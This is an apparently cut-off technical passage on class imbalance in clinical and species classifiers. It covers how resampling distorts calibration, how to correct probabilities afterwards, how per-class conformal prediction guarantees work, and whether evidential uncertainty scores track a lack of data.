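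In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues argue that imbalance looks like a problem mainly because researchers judge models by accuracy. When 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is right 99% of the time. A good model may also label almost every patient healthy if the threshold for predicting disease is a probability of 50%, but a hospital can choose a lower threshold.

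### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to refer a patient who has the disease with probability p. Let M be the cost of missing a case and F the cost of a false alarm. Not referring the patient has an expected cost of p × M, and referring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Referral is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a missed case, in false alarms | Threshold for referral |
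|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

A hospital that uses a threshold of 50% therefore treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary referral. With a threshold of 10%, it accepts up to nine false alarms for each case it finds.

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the classifier made 40 confident errors among the 9,900 patients with sign B. But it also gave each of these patients a 0.4% risk of the rare disease. If a missed case is as bad as 999 false alarms, the doctors should refer all 9,900. If a missed case is only as bad as 99 false alarms, they should refer none, because 9,860 false alarms would be worse than 40 missed cases. On this view, a hospital should act on the risk of the disease, not on the classifier's confidence in the predicted class.

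Rebalancing also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, usually one that nobody made deliberately. In this example, training on equal classes amounts to using a threshold of 1%, as logit adjustment does. This treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm only because there are 99 common cases for every rare one, so a harmless condition of the same rarity would get the same threshold.

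### How resampling inflates the risk of the rare class

Researchers commonly use three methods to make two classes the same size. Random undersampling discards randomly chosen common cases, while random oversampling repeats randomly chosen rare ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new rare cases by picking a real one and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then placing a new case at a random point on the line between them. For example, if one patient is 40 years old with a 60 mm tumour and another is 50 years old with a 100 mm tumour, a synthetic patient a quarter of the way from the first to the second would be 42.5 years old with a 70 mm tumour.

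The patients with sign B show why the estimated risk rises.

| Training data | Rare cases with sign B | Common cases with sign B | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 9,860 | 0.4% |
| Undersampled | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| Oversampled | about 3,960 | 9,860 | 29% |

SMOTE also makes the rare class 99 times as large, so it should raise the risk by a similar amount, though the exact figure depends on where the synthetic cases fall.

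Each method has a further drawback. Undersampling discards 9,800 of the 10,000 cases in this example. Oversampling shows the model each rare patient about 99 times, which makes these patients easier to memorise. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) warns that SMOTE can create patients who could not exist, for instance by interpolating between categories or between laboratory values that constrain each other.

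### Logistic regression and ovarian tumours

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the three methods with logistic regression, which calculates the log odds of an outcome with probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), as a weighted sum of predictors. They simulated 2,000 training sets for each of 24 settings, which differed in the number of patients (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the outcome. Resampling did not raise the median AUC in any setting, and undersampling often lowered it.

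Their main measure of calibration was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to a model's log odds to make its average predicted risk correct. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. The last column of the table gives the value that Bayes' rule predicts from the change in class frequencies alone.

| Patients with the outcome | Median intercept after resampling | Predicted intercept |
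|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.6 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.2 |
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.8 |

Without resampling, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With a calibration intercept of −4.5, a patient whose estimated risk is 50% has a real risk of about 1%. Adjusting the model's intercept on the original training data corrected the average estimated risk in nearly every setting. The exception was a model with 24 predictors that undersampling had left with only about 25 patients in each class. The adjustment could not correct estimated risks that were too extreme, a problem that was worst after SMOTE.

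The team also analysed data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The models predicted malignancy from age, tumour diameter and the number of papillary structures (small projections) in the tumour. On 674 held-out women, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling.

At a threshold of 50%, the models trained on the original data detected about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of tumours in the training data that were malignant, had much the same effect as resampling. With either change, the models detected 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign ones.

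To judge whether the models would help doctors, van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit, which gives credit for true positives and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the threshold, so at 30% each false alarm cancels 0.43 of a detected cancer. At thresholds of 30% or more, the resampled models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than referring nobody. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one, so an estimate of 30% after resampling corresponds to a real risk of about 9%. Doctors who meant to refer women whose risk was above 30% would have referred many whose risk was much lower.

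### Other algorithms and intensive-care data

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more flexible algorithms. These included support vector machines, which look for a boundary that separates the classes by a wide margin, and random forests, which average many decision trees. Others were XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, and two algorithms with undersampling built in. In 18 simulated settings, 50%, 20% or 2% of patients had the outcome, and the models used 8 or 16 predictors.

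On average, no algorithm was better calibrated when trained on resampled data than on the original data. Resampling generally made models overestimate risk, but its effect on AUC depended on the algorithm. The table gives median AUCs for a setting with 8 predictors and an outcome that occurs in 2% of cases.

| Algorithm | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
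| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Leaving the data alone did not guarantee good calibration either. In this setting, each training set had 1,797 patients, about 36 of whom had the outcome. The calibration of models trained on the original data was right on average but varied widely from one training set to the next.

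Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration, but they adjusted only the intercept. This corrects the average risk but leaves the spread of the estimates unchanged. The calibration slope measures that spread, and is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when the risks are too extreme. After oversampling, the support vector machine had a slope of 0.14, so its log odds needed to shrink to about a seventh of their size. A method that also fits the slope could shrink them, so the result does not show that recalibration cannot fix the problem.

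They then predicted death within 90 days for 34,098 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 17% of whom died. They trained the models on 976 patients and tested them on the rest. Every model that used resampling overestimated the risk, and resampling lowered the AUC of every algorithm except the support vector machine, whose AUC rose slightly. The best AUC came from a random forest trained on the original data. Random forests with oversampling were often well calibrated in the simulations, but they were not on these patients.

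### Ten clinical datasets

Andersen and colleagues tested whether these findings hold for a wider range of real prediction tasks. They used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes that affected 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain those models, changing only the class mix. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The median Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

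The table shows four of the tasks, with the share of cases that had the outcome in brackets.

| Task and model | AUC, original | AUC, undersampled | Brier, original | Brier, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%), XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Coronary artery disease (11.1%), logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.089 | 0.212 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care (4.6%), gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.034 | 0.155 |
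| Low blood sugar in intensive care (1.9%), random forest | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.016 | 0.118 |

A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a Brier score roughly equal to the share of patients with the outcome. All four models trained on undersampled data had worse Brier scores than that, even though they ranked patients well.

Andersen and colleagues found that resampling improved the AUC on only one task, low blood sugar. The original model was also badly calibrated on this task, with a slope of 0.11. Undersampling raised the slope to 0.56 but made the model overestimate average risk even more.

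At least one comparison in the study looks unreliable. For cardiovascular death, which affected about 3% of patients, the model listed as trained on the original data had a Brier score of 0.201 and an intercept of −3.3. Balancing the classes should produce an intercept of about −3.6, so this model may already have been affected by some form of rebalancing. The results from the other datasets don't depend on this model.

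Official guidance is less strict than the statisticians' advice. The 2024 statement of *TRIPOD+AI*, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, defines class imbalance neutrally as unequal numbers of people with and without the outcome. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026), the guideline requires researchers to justify resampling and recalibration, but the article still lists undersampling and SMOTE as ways to handle imbalance.

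### Correcting probabilities after resampling

Some developers undersample for a practical reason, which is that training on millions of records takes a long time. They can then correct the probabilities. If they kept a fraction β of the common cases and all the rare ones, and the model gives the rare class a probability q, the Bayes correction becomes

p = βq / (βq + 1 − q)

For sign B, q is 28.7% and β is 1/99, so p is 0.4%, as in the original data. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar correction. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected resampled models and had the same AUC.

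The formula is exact only if q is correct for the undersampled data. Platt scaling instead learns the correction from separate cases with the real class frequencies. It fits two numbers, a and b, in

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × q

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that Platt scaling applied to q cannot properly correct a model that is perfect on the undersampled data. For such a model, the log odds of the corrected probability should be log β + log(q / (1 − q)), which is not a straight line in q. If β is 1/99, a q of 50% should become 1%, 90% should become 8.3%, and 99% should become 50%. A Platt curve that is right at the first two points gives only 13% at the third, so it greatly underestimates the risk of the patients most likely to have the disease. Using the log odds of q instead of q solves this problem.

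Phelps and colleagues simulated models with different kinds of error and compared the corrected probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) in percentage points for an outcome that affected 11% of cases. They used a million cases to fit the corrections. The last column gives the error when the correction uses a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

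| Model before correction | Formula | Platt scaling | Platt scaling on log odds | Flexible curve on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities too close to 50% | 5.07 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Probabilities too extreme | 12.11 | 2.48 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Nearly right on average, with random errors | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The formula performs very badly when the model has a systematic error, and ordinary Platt scaling works well for only one kind of error. The flexible curve is the safest choice here, but it needs enough rare cases. When only 0.2% of 100,000 cases had the outcome, the curve's error for the perfect model was about two and a half times that of Platt scaling on log odds.

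The formula has further problems with tree models. In *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024), the same researchers used random forests to predict wildfires in part of Alberta. After correction, the expected number of fires still changed substantially with the fraction of common cases kept and the number of predictors considered at each split, although neither should affect it.

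A simulation in which Phelps and colleagues kept 3% of the common cases helps explain the second effect. The highest predicted probability was 95.2% in a forest with two candidate predictors at each split and 98.4% in one with ten. Correction widened the gap, to 37.3% and 64.9%, because the formula magnifies small differences near 100%. Even without undersampling, single trees grown until they fitted all their training data overestimated the frequency of the rare class by up to 23%. This contradicts the common belief that trees are biased against rare classes, although the researchers note that other studies have found such a bias.

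SMOTE may need a different correction, because it changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five two-class datasets. SMOTE raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.061, and Platt scaling then lowered it to 0.021. Four of the datasets had fewer than four common cases for every rare one, which may help explain why the increase was small.

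Applying the formula to gradient boosting after SMOTE raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to held-out data, lowered it to 0.026. Liu attributes the formula's failure to SMOTE's invented cases. But gradient boosting already had an ECE of 0.082 without resampling, so even a perfect correction for SMOTE would have left most of the error.

In Liu's most extreme result, undersampling a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small size of the resulting training set, about 50 cases, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave almost the same ECE. But that sample also had equal classes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the changed class frequencies.

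### Several classes, and classes the model cannot separate

Critics can reply that this evidence comes from two-class problems and mostly from tables of clinical measurements, whereas a skin classifier must choose among seven classes of image. With seven classes there are 42 ways to mistake one class for another, and each may have a different cost. One threshold is then not enough. The same reasoning still applies, though, because a hospital can choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

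expected cost of action a = Σₖ pₖ × cost of a when the true class is k

The classifier gives the image probabilities of 84% for nevus, 11% for melanoma and 4% for dermatofibroma. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a melanoma probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, so the patient should have one. Logit adjustment would label the same image dermatofibroma, which is benign, because rebalancing favours the rarest class rather than the most dangerous one. Using the biopsy threshold requires agreement on how bad each error is, and probabilities that are accurate even when they are small.

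A more serious objection is that a lower threshold cannot help with a class the model never learned to separate, because changing the threshold does not change how the model ranks patients. If a model's scores are no better than chance, finding 80% of the rare cases means raising a false alarm for about 80% of the common ones. A lower threshold can help a model like Nagarajan and Venkatapathy's chest X-ray prototype, which never reported most conditions but ranked patients better than chance, but not a network that has memorised its few rare examples and does not generalise to new ones.

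Of the three clinical studies, the one by Carriero and colleagues provides the best evidence for this objection. When the outcome occurred in 2% of cases, undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUC from 0.71 to 0.84, which changing the threshold could not have done. But logistic regression also reached 0.84 on the original data, so choosing another algorithm would have worked just as well. That solution is harder to apply to images, because logistic regression on raw pixels is rarely a serious alternative to a deep network.

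Andersen and colleagues also tested only resampling to equal class sizes, and acknowledge that milder resampling might distort the probabilities less while still changing what a model learns. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues accept that resampling followed by recalibration could be worthwhile, but only if resampling improves how well the model tells the classes apart. Studies of whether rebalancing helps deep networks have had conflicting results.

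## The argument that each class needs its own coverage guarantee

Thresholds based on costs need accurate small probabilities, which are hard to get from a network trained on only a handful of rare cases. Some researchers propose having the classifier return a set of candidate labels, an approach that depends less on that accuracy. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, and these researchers want to guarantee a coverage of, for example, 90%, ideally within each class.

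### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction is the usual way to get such a guarantee, and it works with any trained classifier. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the network gives that label.
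2. Take n labelled cases that the network did not see in training, known as calibration cases, and compute the score of each one's true label.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.92, a set includes every label with a probability of at least 8%. The image with probabilities of 84% for nevus, 11% for melanoma and 4% for dermatofibroma therefore gets the set {nevus, melanoma}.

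The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true if they are all drawn at random from the same population. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. This argument doesn't require accurate probabilities, so a poor network also reaches 90% coverage, but with larger prediction sets.

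### How overall coverage can leave out a class

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage within each class, weighted by the class's share of cases. If a rare class makes up 1% of cases and its label never appears in a prediction set, overall coverage can still reach 90% if the sets cover about 90.9% of the other cases, because 0.99 × 90.9% ≈ 90%.

The earlier example of 10,000 cases shows how this happens. The 9,860 common cases with sign B all score 0.004 on their true label. Since they make up more than 90% of cases, 0.004 becomes the threshold, and a label enters a set only if its probability is at least 99.6%. Patients with sign B get the set {common}. Patients with sign A, 60% of whom have the rare disease, get an empty set. Overall coverage is 98.6%, well above the target, but coverage of the rare class is zero.

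A milder version of this problem occurs with real skin images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) built prediction sets for HAM10000 using 500 calibration images. The sets met the overall coverage target, but coverage was above the target for nevi and below it for every other class, including melanoma. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across patient groups in Alzheimer's disease forecasts, where excess coverage of easy-to-predict patients hides poor coverage of high-risk patients.

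### A separate threshold for each class

The direct remedy is to compute each class's threshold from that class's calibration cases alone. To decide whether to include dermatofibroma in a new case's set, one compares the case's dermatofibroma score with the scores of known dermatofibromas. The guarantee then holds within each class, so on average at least 90% of dermatofibromas get a set that includes the right label.

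Separate thresholds also protect against changes in class frequencies. Suppose a class with zero coverage grows from 1% to 10% of patients while coverage of the other classes stays at 90.9%. Overall coverage then falls from 90% to 82%. Mehrtens and colleagues saw the overall guarantee fail when they changed the class proportions in a test set of tissue images. With separate thresholds, each class keeps its 90% coverage as long as its cases look the same as before.

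A separate guarantee for each class requires enough calibration cases from that class. With eight cases, a new case of the class has a one-in-nine chance of scoring higher than all of them, so even a threshold at the highest of the eight scores guarantees only 8/9, or 89%, coverage. To guarantee 90%, the method has to set the threshold at infinity, which adds the label to every prediction set. Nine cases are just enough, because 9/10 is 90%. A 95% guarantee takes 19 cases and a 99% guarantee takes 99.

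Rare classes often fall short of this. At HAM10000's proportions, 500 calibration images include about six dermatofibromas, so every patient's set would have to list dermatofibroma. The shortage is worse in collections with many classes. Pl@ntNet-300K has photographs of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 covers 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that the median species has three held-out images in Pl@ntNet and two in iNaturalist. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025), sets built with a separate threshold for each species and a 90% target contained an average of 780 species on Pl@ntNet and 7,430 on iNaturalist.

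More calibration data would not always help. In the 10,000-case example, 40% of rare cases have sign B, so the rare class's own threshold must be high enough to include them. All 9,900 patients with sign B then get the set {common, rare}. Covering the 40 rare cases among them therefore means leaving the diagnosis open for all 9,900.

One way to work with limited data is to pool classes. The method in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes with similar scores and computes one threshold per group, so the guarantee holds for each group, not for each class. Classes that the method cannot assign to a group get the common threshold, so pooling helps the rarest classes least. On Pl@ntNet, Ding and colleagues found that the method left 40% of species with coverage of 50% or less, about the same as using a single threshold for all species.

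### Dividing the probability by class frequency

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One keeps a single threshold but changes the score to what they call prevalence-adjusted softmax, which is the network's probability for each class divided by the class's share of the training data. The same division converts probabilities to an equal class mix. The method then includes the labels with the highest ratios.

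The aim is to raise macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the classes' coverage. Suppose we add label y to the prediction set of every patient who looks like x. This increases the average set size by P(x), the share of all patients who look like x, and the coverage of class y by P(x | y), the share of patients in class y who look like x. The gain in coverage per unit of set size is P(x | y) / P(x), which equals P(y | x) / P(y) by Bayes' rule. If the probabilities are correct, including the labels with the highest ratios therefore gives the highest macro-coverage for a given average set size.

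The method keeps the 90% guarantee for all cases together, because the proof of that guarantee holds for any score. It doesn't guarantee coverage for individual classes, or even average coverage across classes. It works well in the 10,000-case example, where patients with sign A get the set {rare} and those with sign B get {common}, so coverage of the rare class rises from zero to 60% with an average of one label per set.

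But the rarest class isn't always the one that matters most. With HAM10000's class frequencies, the image with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% has ratios of 1.3 for nevus, 1.0 for melanoma and 3.7 for dermatofibroma. If the threshold is 1.2, the set contains the two benign labels and omits melanoma. For such cases, Ding and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each ratio by a weight for the class's importance. They used it to favour the 33 Pl@ntNet species at risk of extinction, giving them up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. Coverage of these species rose, sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change.

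### Interpolating between thresholds

The other compromise starts from the separate thresholds and moves each one towards the common threshold:

threshold for class y = τ × (class y's own threshold) + (1 − τ) × (common threshold)

When τ is 0, every class uses the common threshold, and when τ is 1, each class uses its own. If a class has too few calibration cases, its own threshold would be infinite, so the method replaces it with 1, the highest possible score.

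Lowering τ from 1 to 0.99 removes nearly all of the unnecessary labels. Suppose the common threshold is 0.9 and a species has no calibration images. With τ at 1, the species enters every set. With τ at 0.99, its threshold is 0.999, so it enters only when the network gives it a probability of at least 0.1%. Most rare species fall below that for most images, because networks give them a probability near zero.

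The guarantee is weaker, with overall coverage of at least 80% for a 90% target. The interpolated threshold lies between the common threshold and the class's own, so a set can miss the true label only if the label's score exceeds at least one of them. The score exceeds each threshold at most 10% of the time, so the set misses the true label at most 20% of the time. Ding and colleagues constructed an artificial case with only 81% coverage, but coverage on their real data stayed above 90%.

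### Results on Pl@ntNet and iNaturalist

Ding and colleagues trained a standard image network on each collection and aimed for 90% coverage. Macro-coverage in the table gives every species equal weight. The next column shows the share of species whose prediction sets contained the right label at most half the time.

| Data | Method | Overall coverage | Macro-coverage | Species at 50% or less | Average set size |
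|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | Common threshold | 90.7% | 52.5% | 38.9% | 1.6 |
| Pl@ntNet | Separate thresholds | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% | 780 |
| Pl@ntNet | Divided by frequency | 90.2% | 75.5% | 16.7% | 2.6 |
| Pl@ntNet | Interpolated, τ = 0.99 | 90.5% | 78.5% | 15.1% | 4.0 |
| Pl@ntNet | Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 90.8% | 85.6% | 9.8% | 7.6 |
| iNaturalist | Common threshold | 90.2% | 84.9% | 5.8% | 10.9 |
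| iNaturalist | Separate thresholds | 95.4% | 99.2% | 0% | 7,430 |
| iNaturalist | Divided by frequency | 90.0% | 87.5% | 4.2% | 11.3 |
| iNaturalist | Interpolated, τ = 0.99 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 2.0% | 31.1 |
| iNaturalist | Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 93.4% | 94.7% | 1.0% | 55.8 |

On Pl@ntNet, dividing by class frequency adds one label to the average set and cuts the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180. The improvement is well worth the extra label, but coverage was still zero for one of the three endangered species that Ding and colleagues illustrate, even with an average of six labels per set. On iNaturalist, the common threshold already covers most species well, and further gains require more labels.

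The figures for individual species are uncertain because 69% of the species in Pl@ntNet and 90% of those in iNaturalist have fewer than ten test images. A species with one test image can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on smaller versions of the collections, with 330 species from Pl@ntNet, 857 from iNaturalist, and 100 test images per species. They found similar averages over species.

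Neither compromise guarantees macro-coverage. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) provides a method that does. The method weights the calibration scores so that every class counts equally, then uses a slightly stricter threshold to allow for classes with few cases. Combined with division by class frequency, it reached 90% macro-coverage on the smaller version of iNaturalist with an average of 7.5 labels, while separate thresholds needed 206.

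Classes without calibration cases limit this method too, because it has to count every case from those classes as a miss. In the full Pl@ntNet collection, 105 of the 1,081 species have no calibration images. They make up 9.7% of the total weight, nearly all of the 10% that a 90% guarantee allows the method to miss. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let users lower the weight of such classes after seeing the calibration counts, but the guarantee then provides little assurance for those classes.

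### Tail-Aware Conformal Prediction

Liu, Huang and Ong (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, make it harder for common labels to enter a set. Their method, Tail-Aware Conformal Prediction, divides the classes into a common group, which in the main experiments makes up about half of all cases, and a rare group. It ranks the labels for each case by probability and adds a penalty to the score of common labels:

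new score = old score + λ × max(rank − k, 0)

The scores of rare labels don't change. Suppose λ is 1, k is 2, and the third-ranked label has a probability of 5%. Its score is 0.95 if it is rare and 1.95 if it is common. The penalty excludes some common labels, so the threshold has to rise to keep overall coverage at 90%, and the higher threshold includes more rare labels.

The method keeps the overall guarantee. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for some value of k, the common group's coverage exceeds the rare group's by no more than it does under standard conformal prediction. But this result is weak, because setting k to the number of classes removes the penalty and leaves the gap unchanged. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. The table gives results for a 90% target, with 1 minus the probability as the old score. The gap between the groups' coverage is in percentage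 points.

| Data (largest class / smallest class) | Method | Coverage gap | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (100) | Common threshold | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100-LT (100) | One threshold per group | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100-LT (100) | Tail-aware | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet-LT (25) | Common threshold | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet-LT (25) | One threshold per group | 2.0 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet-LT (25) | Tail-aware | 1.2 | 17.9 |

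The penalty nearly closes the gap while making the sets only slightly larger. But using a separate threshold for each of the two groups achieves most of that improvement and also guarantees coverage for each group. With either method, a group's overall coverage can hide differences between its classes, and some rare classes may have full coverage while others have none.

A soft version of the method addresses this by making the penalty proportional to each class's frequency. Liu and colleagues judge it by the average gap between each class's coverage and 90%. On the same version of ImageNet-LT, this gap fell from 18.9 to 16.0 points, but the average set grew from 15.3 to 37.6 labels. They describe the increase in set size as modest, but it was modest only for some of the other scores they tested.

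The average distance is also a poor measure here. The test set has 2,453 images for 1,000 classes, or about two and a half per class. If a class had a true coverage of 90% but only two test images, its measured coverage would be 16 points away from 90% on average, so much of the remaining 16-point distance could be chance. Separate thresholds put 943 of the 1,000 labels in the average set, yet they scored 10.0 points, better than the soft method, even though the measure counts excess coverage as an error.

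Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, one could not show an improvement in the coverage of the worst-covered class, even with a method that saw the test labels. For classes without calibration cases, their method predicts a threshold from the network's final-layer weights, which indicate how easily the network confuses a class with others. On ImageNet, it raised the coverage of the worst-covered such class by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) without enlarging the prediction sets. On iNaturalist, it made no difference. The predicted thresholds also do not guarantee coverage for each class.

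### Large sets and small calibration samples

A set helps only if someone can pick the right label from it. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert, who always recognises the right label if it is in the set, and a guesser, who picks a label from the set at random. The expert does best with separate thresholds, because only coverage matters for this user. A guesser choosing among 780 species is right about once in 780 tries. Dividing by class frequency made the results more even across species than a common threshold did, both for experts and for users who sometimes guess. The simulation leaves out the effort of searching a long list.

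In medicine, even a small prediction set can be useless. A test for one disease has only three possible non-empty sets, {disease}, {no disease} and {disease, no disease}, and the last does not help the doctor choose between them. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven HAM10000 classes into benign and malignant, they found that most sets at high coverage levels contained labels from both groups. Such a set correctly shows that the image is inconclusive. A moderate predicted probability of melanoma would show this too, and a doctor could also compare it with a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be.

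The guarantee is also less dependable for small classes than it appears, because it is an average over the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, repeatedly calibrated a classifier of colon tissue with different samples. With a 90% target, 19% of the samples led to coverage below 85% when each contained ten images, and none did when each contained 200.

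The same problem affects any class that has barely enough calibration cases. With nine cases, the threshold is the highest of nine scores, and the chance that the class's true coverage is below 85% is 0.85⁹, or 23%. A hospital usually calibrates once and uses the result for years, so an unlucky sample affects every later patient with that disease. Holding back more cases of the rare disease for calibration would reduce this risk but leave fewer for training.

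### Coverage for a class and coverage for a patient

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients on average but for none of those under 25. Separate thresholds for each class leave the same problem within each class. If nine in ten melanomas look typical and the rest look like moles, prediction sets that include melanoma for all of the typical ones and none of the others meet a 90% guarantee. The patients whose melanomas look like moles are also the most likely to get a confident wrong diagnosis. Demanding 90% coverage for every possible image cannot solve this, because no method can guarantee that without assumptions about the data, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* notes.

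A guarantee for each class also doesn't cover how often a given set is right, which is what a doctor wants to know. It covers only how often the set includes the true diagnosis among patients who share that diagnosis. In the 10,000-case example, separate thresholds cover all of the rare cases and 99.6% of the common ones. Yet the 100 patients with sign A get the set {rare}, and 40 of them don't have the rare disease. The classifier's original confidence of 60% was accurate for these patients, while the set with its 90% guarantee for each class could mislead their doctor.

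Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against treating a one-label set as a reliable diagnosis. For hospitals that want to act on the most certain predictions, they recommend using held-out cases to find a confidence level above which a chosen share of predictions is right. This addresses the doctor's question more directly, but like the ECE, it averages over common and rare classes, so it can hide errors on the rare ones.

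## Whether uncertainty scores respond to a lack of data

Evidential methods treat a low total of evidence as a sign that the network has learned little about a case. Xia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues rely on this assumption when they try to give every class fair uncertainty estimates. If the uncertainty score measures a lack of knowledge, it should fall as developers add similar training examples and be higher where examples are few. Mathematical work on evidential deep learning (EDL) suggests that its scores need not do either. The uncertainty scores of Bayesian neural networks respond to class imbalance in some experiments, but it is hard to tell whether they respond to the number of examples in a class or to the class's share of the data.

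### What an ideal evidential network learns

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what an evidential network would output if training succeeded perfectly. Their theorem covers a wide family of losses that combine two terms. One favours probability for the true class. The other, the regulariser, penalises the Dirichlet distribution for moving away from the prior, with a strength λ that the developer chooses. If the first term is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, the ideal parameter for class k is

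αₖ = prior for class k + ν × P(k | x)

where ν = 1/λ and P(k | x) is the true share of class k among cases that look like x. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

The derivation is short. Let q be the distribution the network outputs over possible sets of class probabilities p.

1. Averaged over the true labels of cases that look like x, the cross-entropy is −Σₖ P(k | x) log pₖ.
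2. The regulariser is λ times the average of log q(p) − log prior(p).
3. Adding the two and dividing by λ gives the average of log q(p) − log prior(p) − ν Σₖ P(k | x) log pₖ.
4. This is lowest when q(p) is proportional to prior(p) multiplied by each pₖ raised to the power ν P(k | x).
5. A Dirichlet density is proportional to the product of each pₖ raised to the power αₖ − 1, so step 4 adds ν P(k | x) to each class's parameter.

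The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. It therefore describes the ideal result of training, which a real network may fall short of, especially on classes with few examples.

### The same uncertainty mass for 100 cases and for 9,900

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 100 patients have sign A and 9,900 have sign B. The table gives the ideal output for each sign with a prior of 1 and ν = 10. The last two rows show what the output would be if evidence were a count of training cases. Each pair of values lists the rare class first, then the common class.

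| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 100 | 9,900 |
| True probabilities | 60%, 40% | 0.4%, 99.6% |
| Ideal EDL parameters | 7, 5 | 1.04, 10.96 |
| Uncertainty mass | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Parameters from counting cases | 61, 41 | 41, 9,861 |
| Uncertainty mass from counting cases | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

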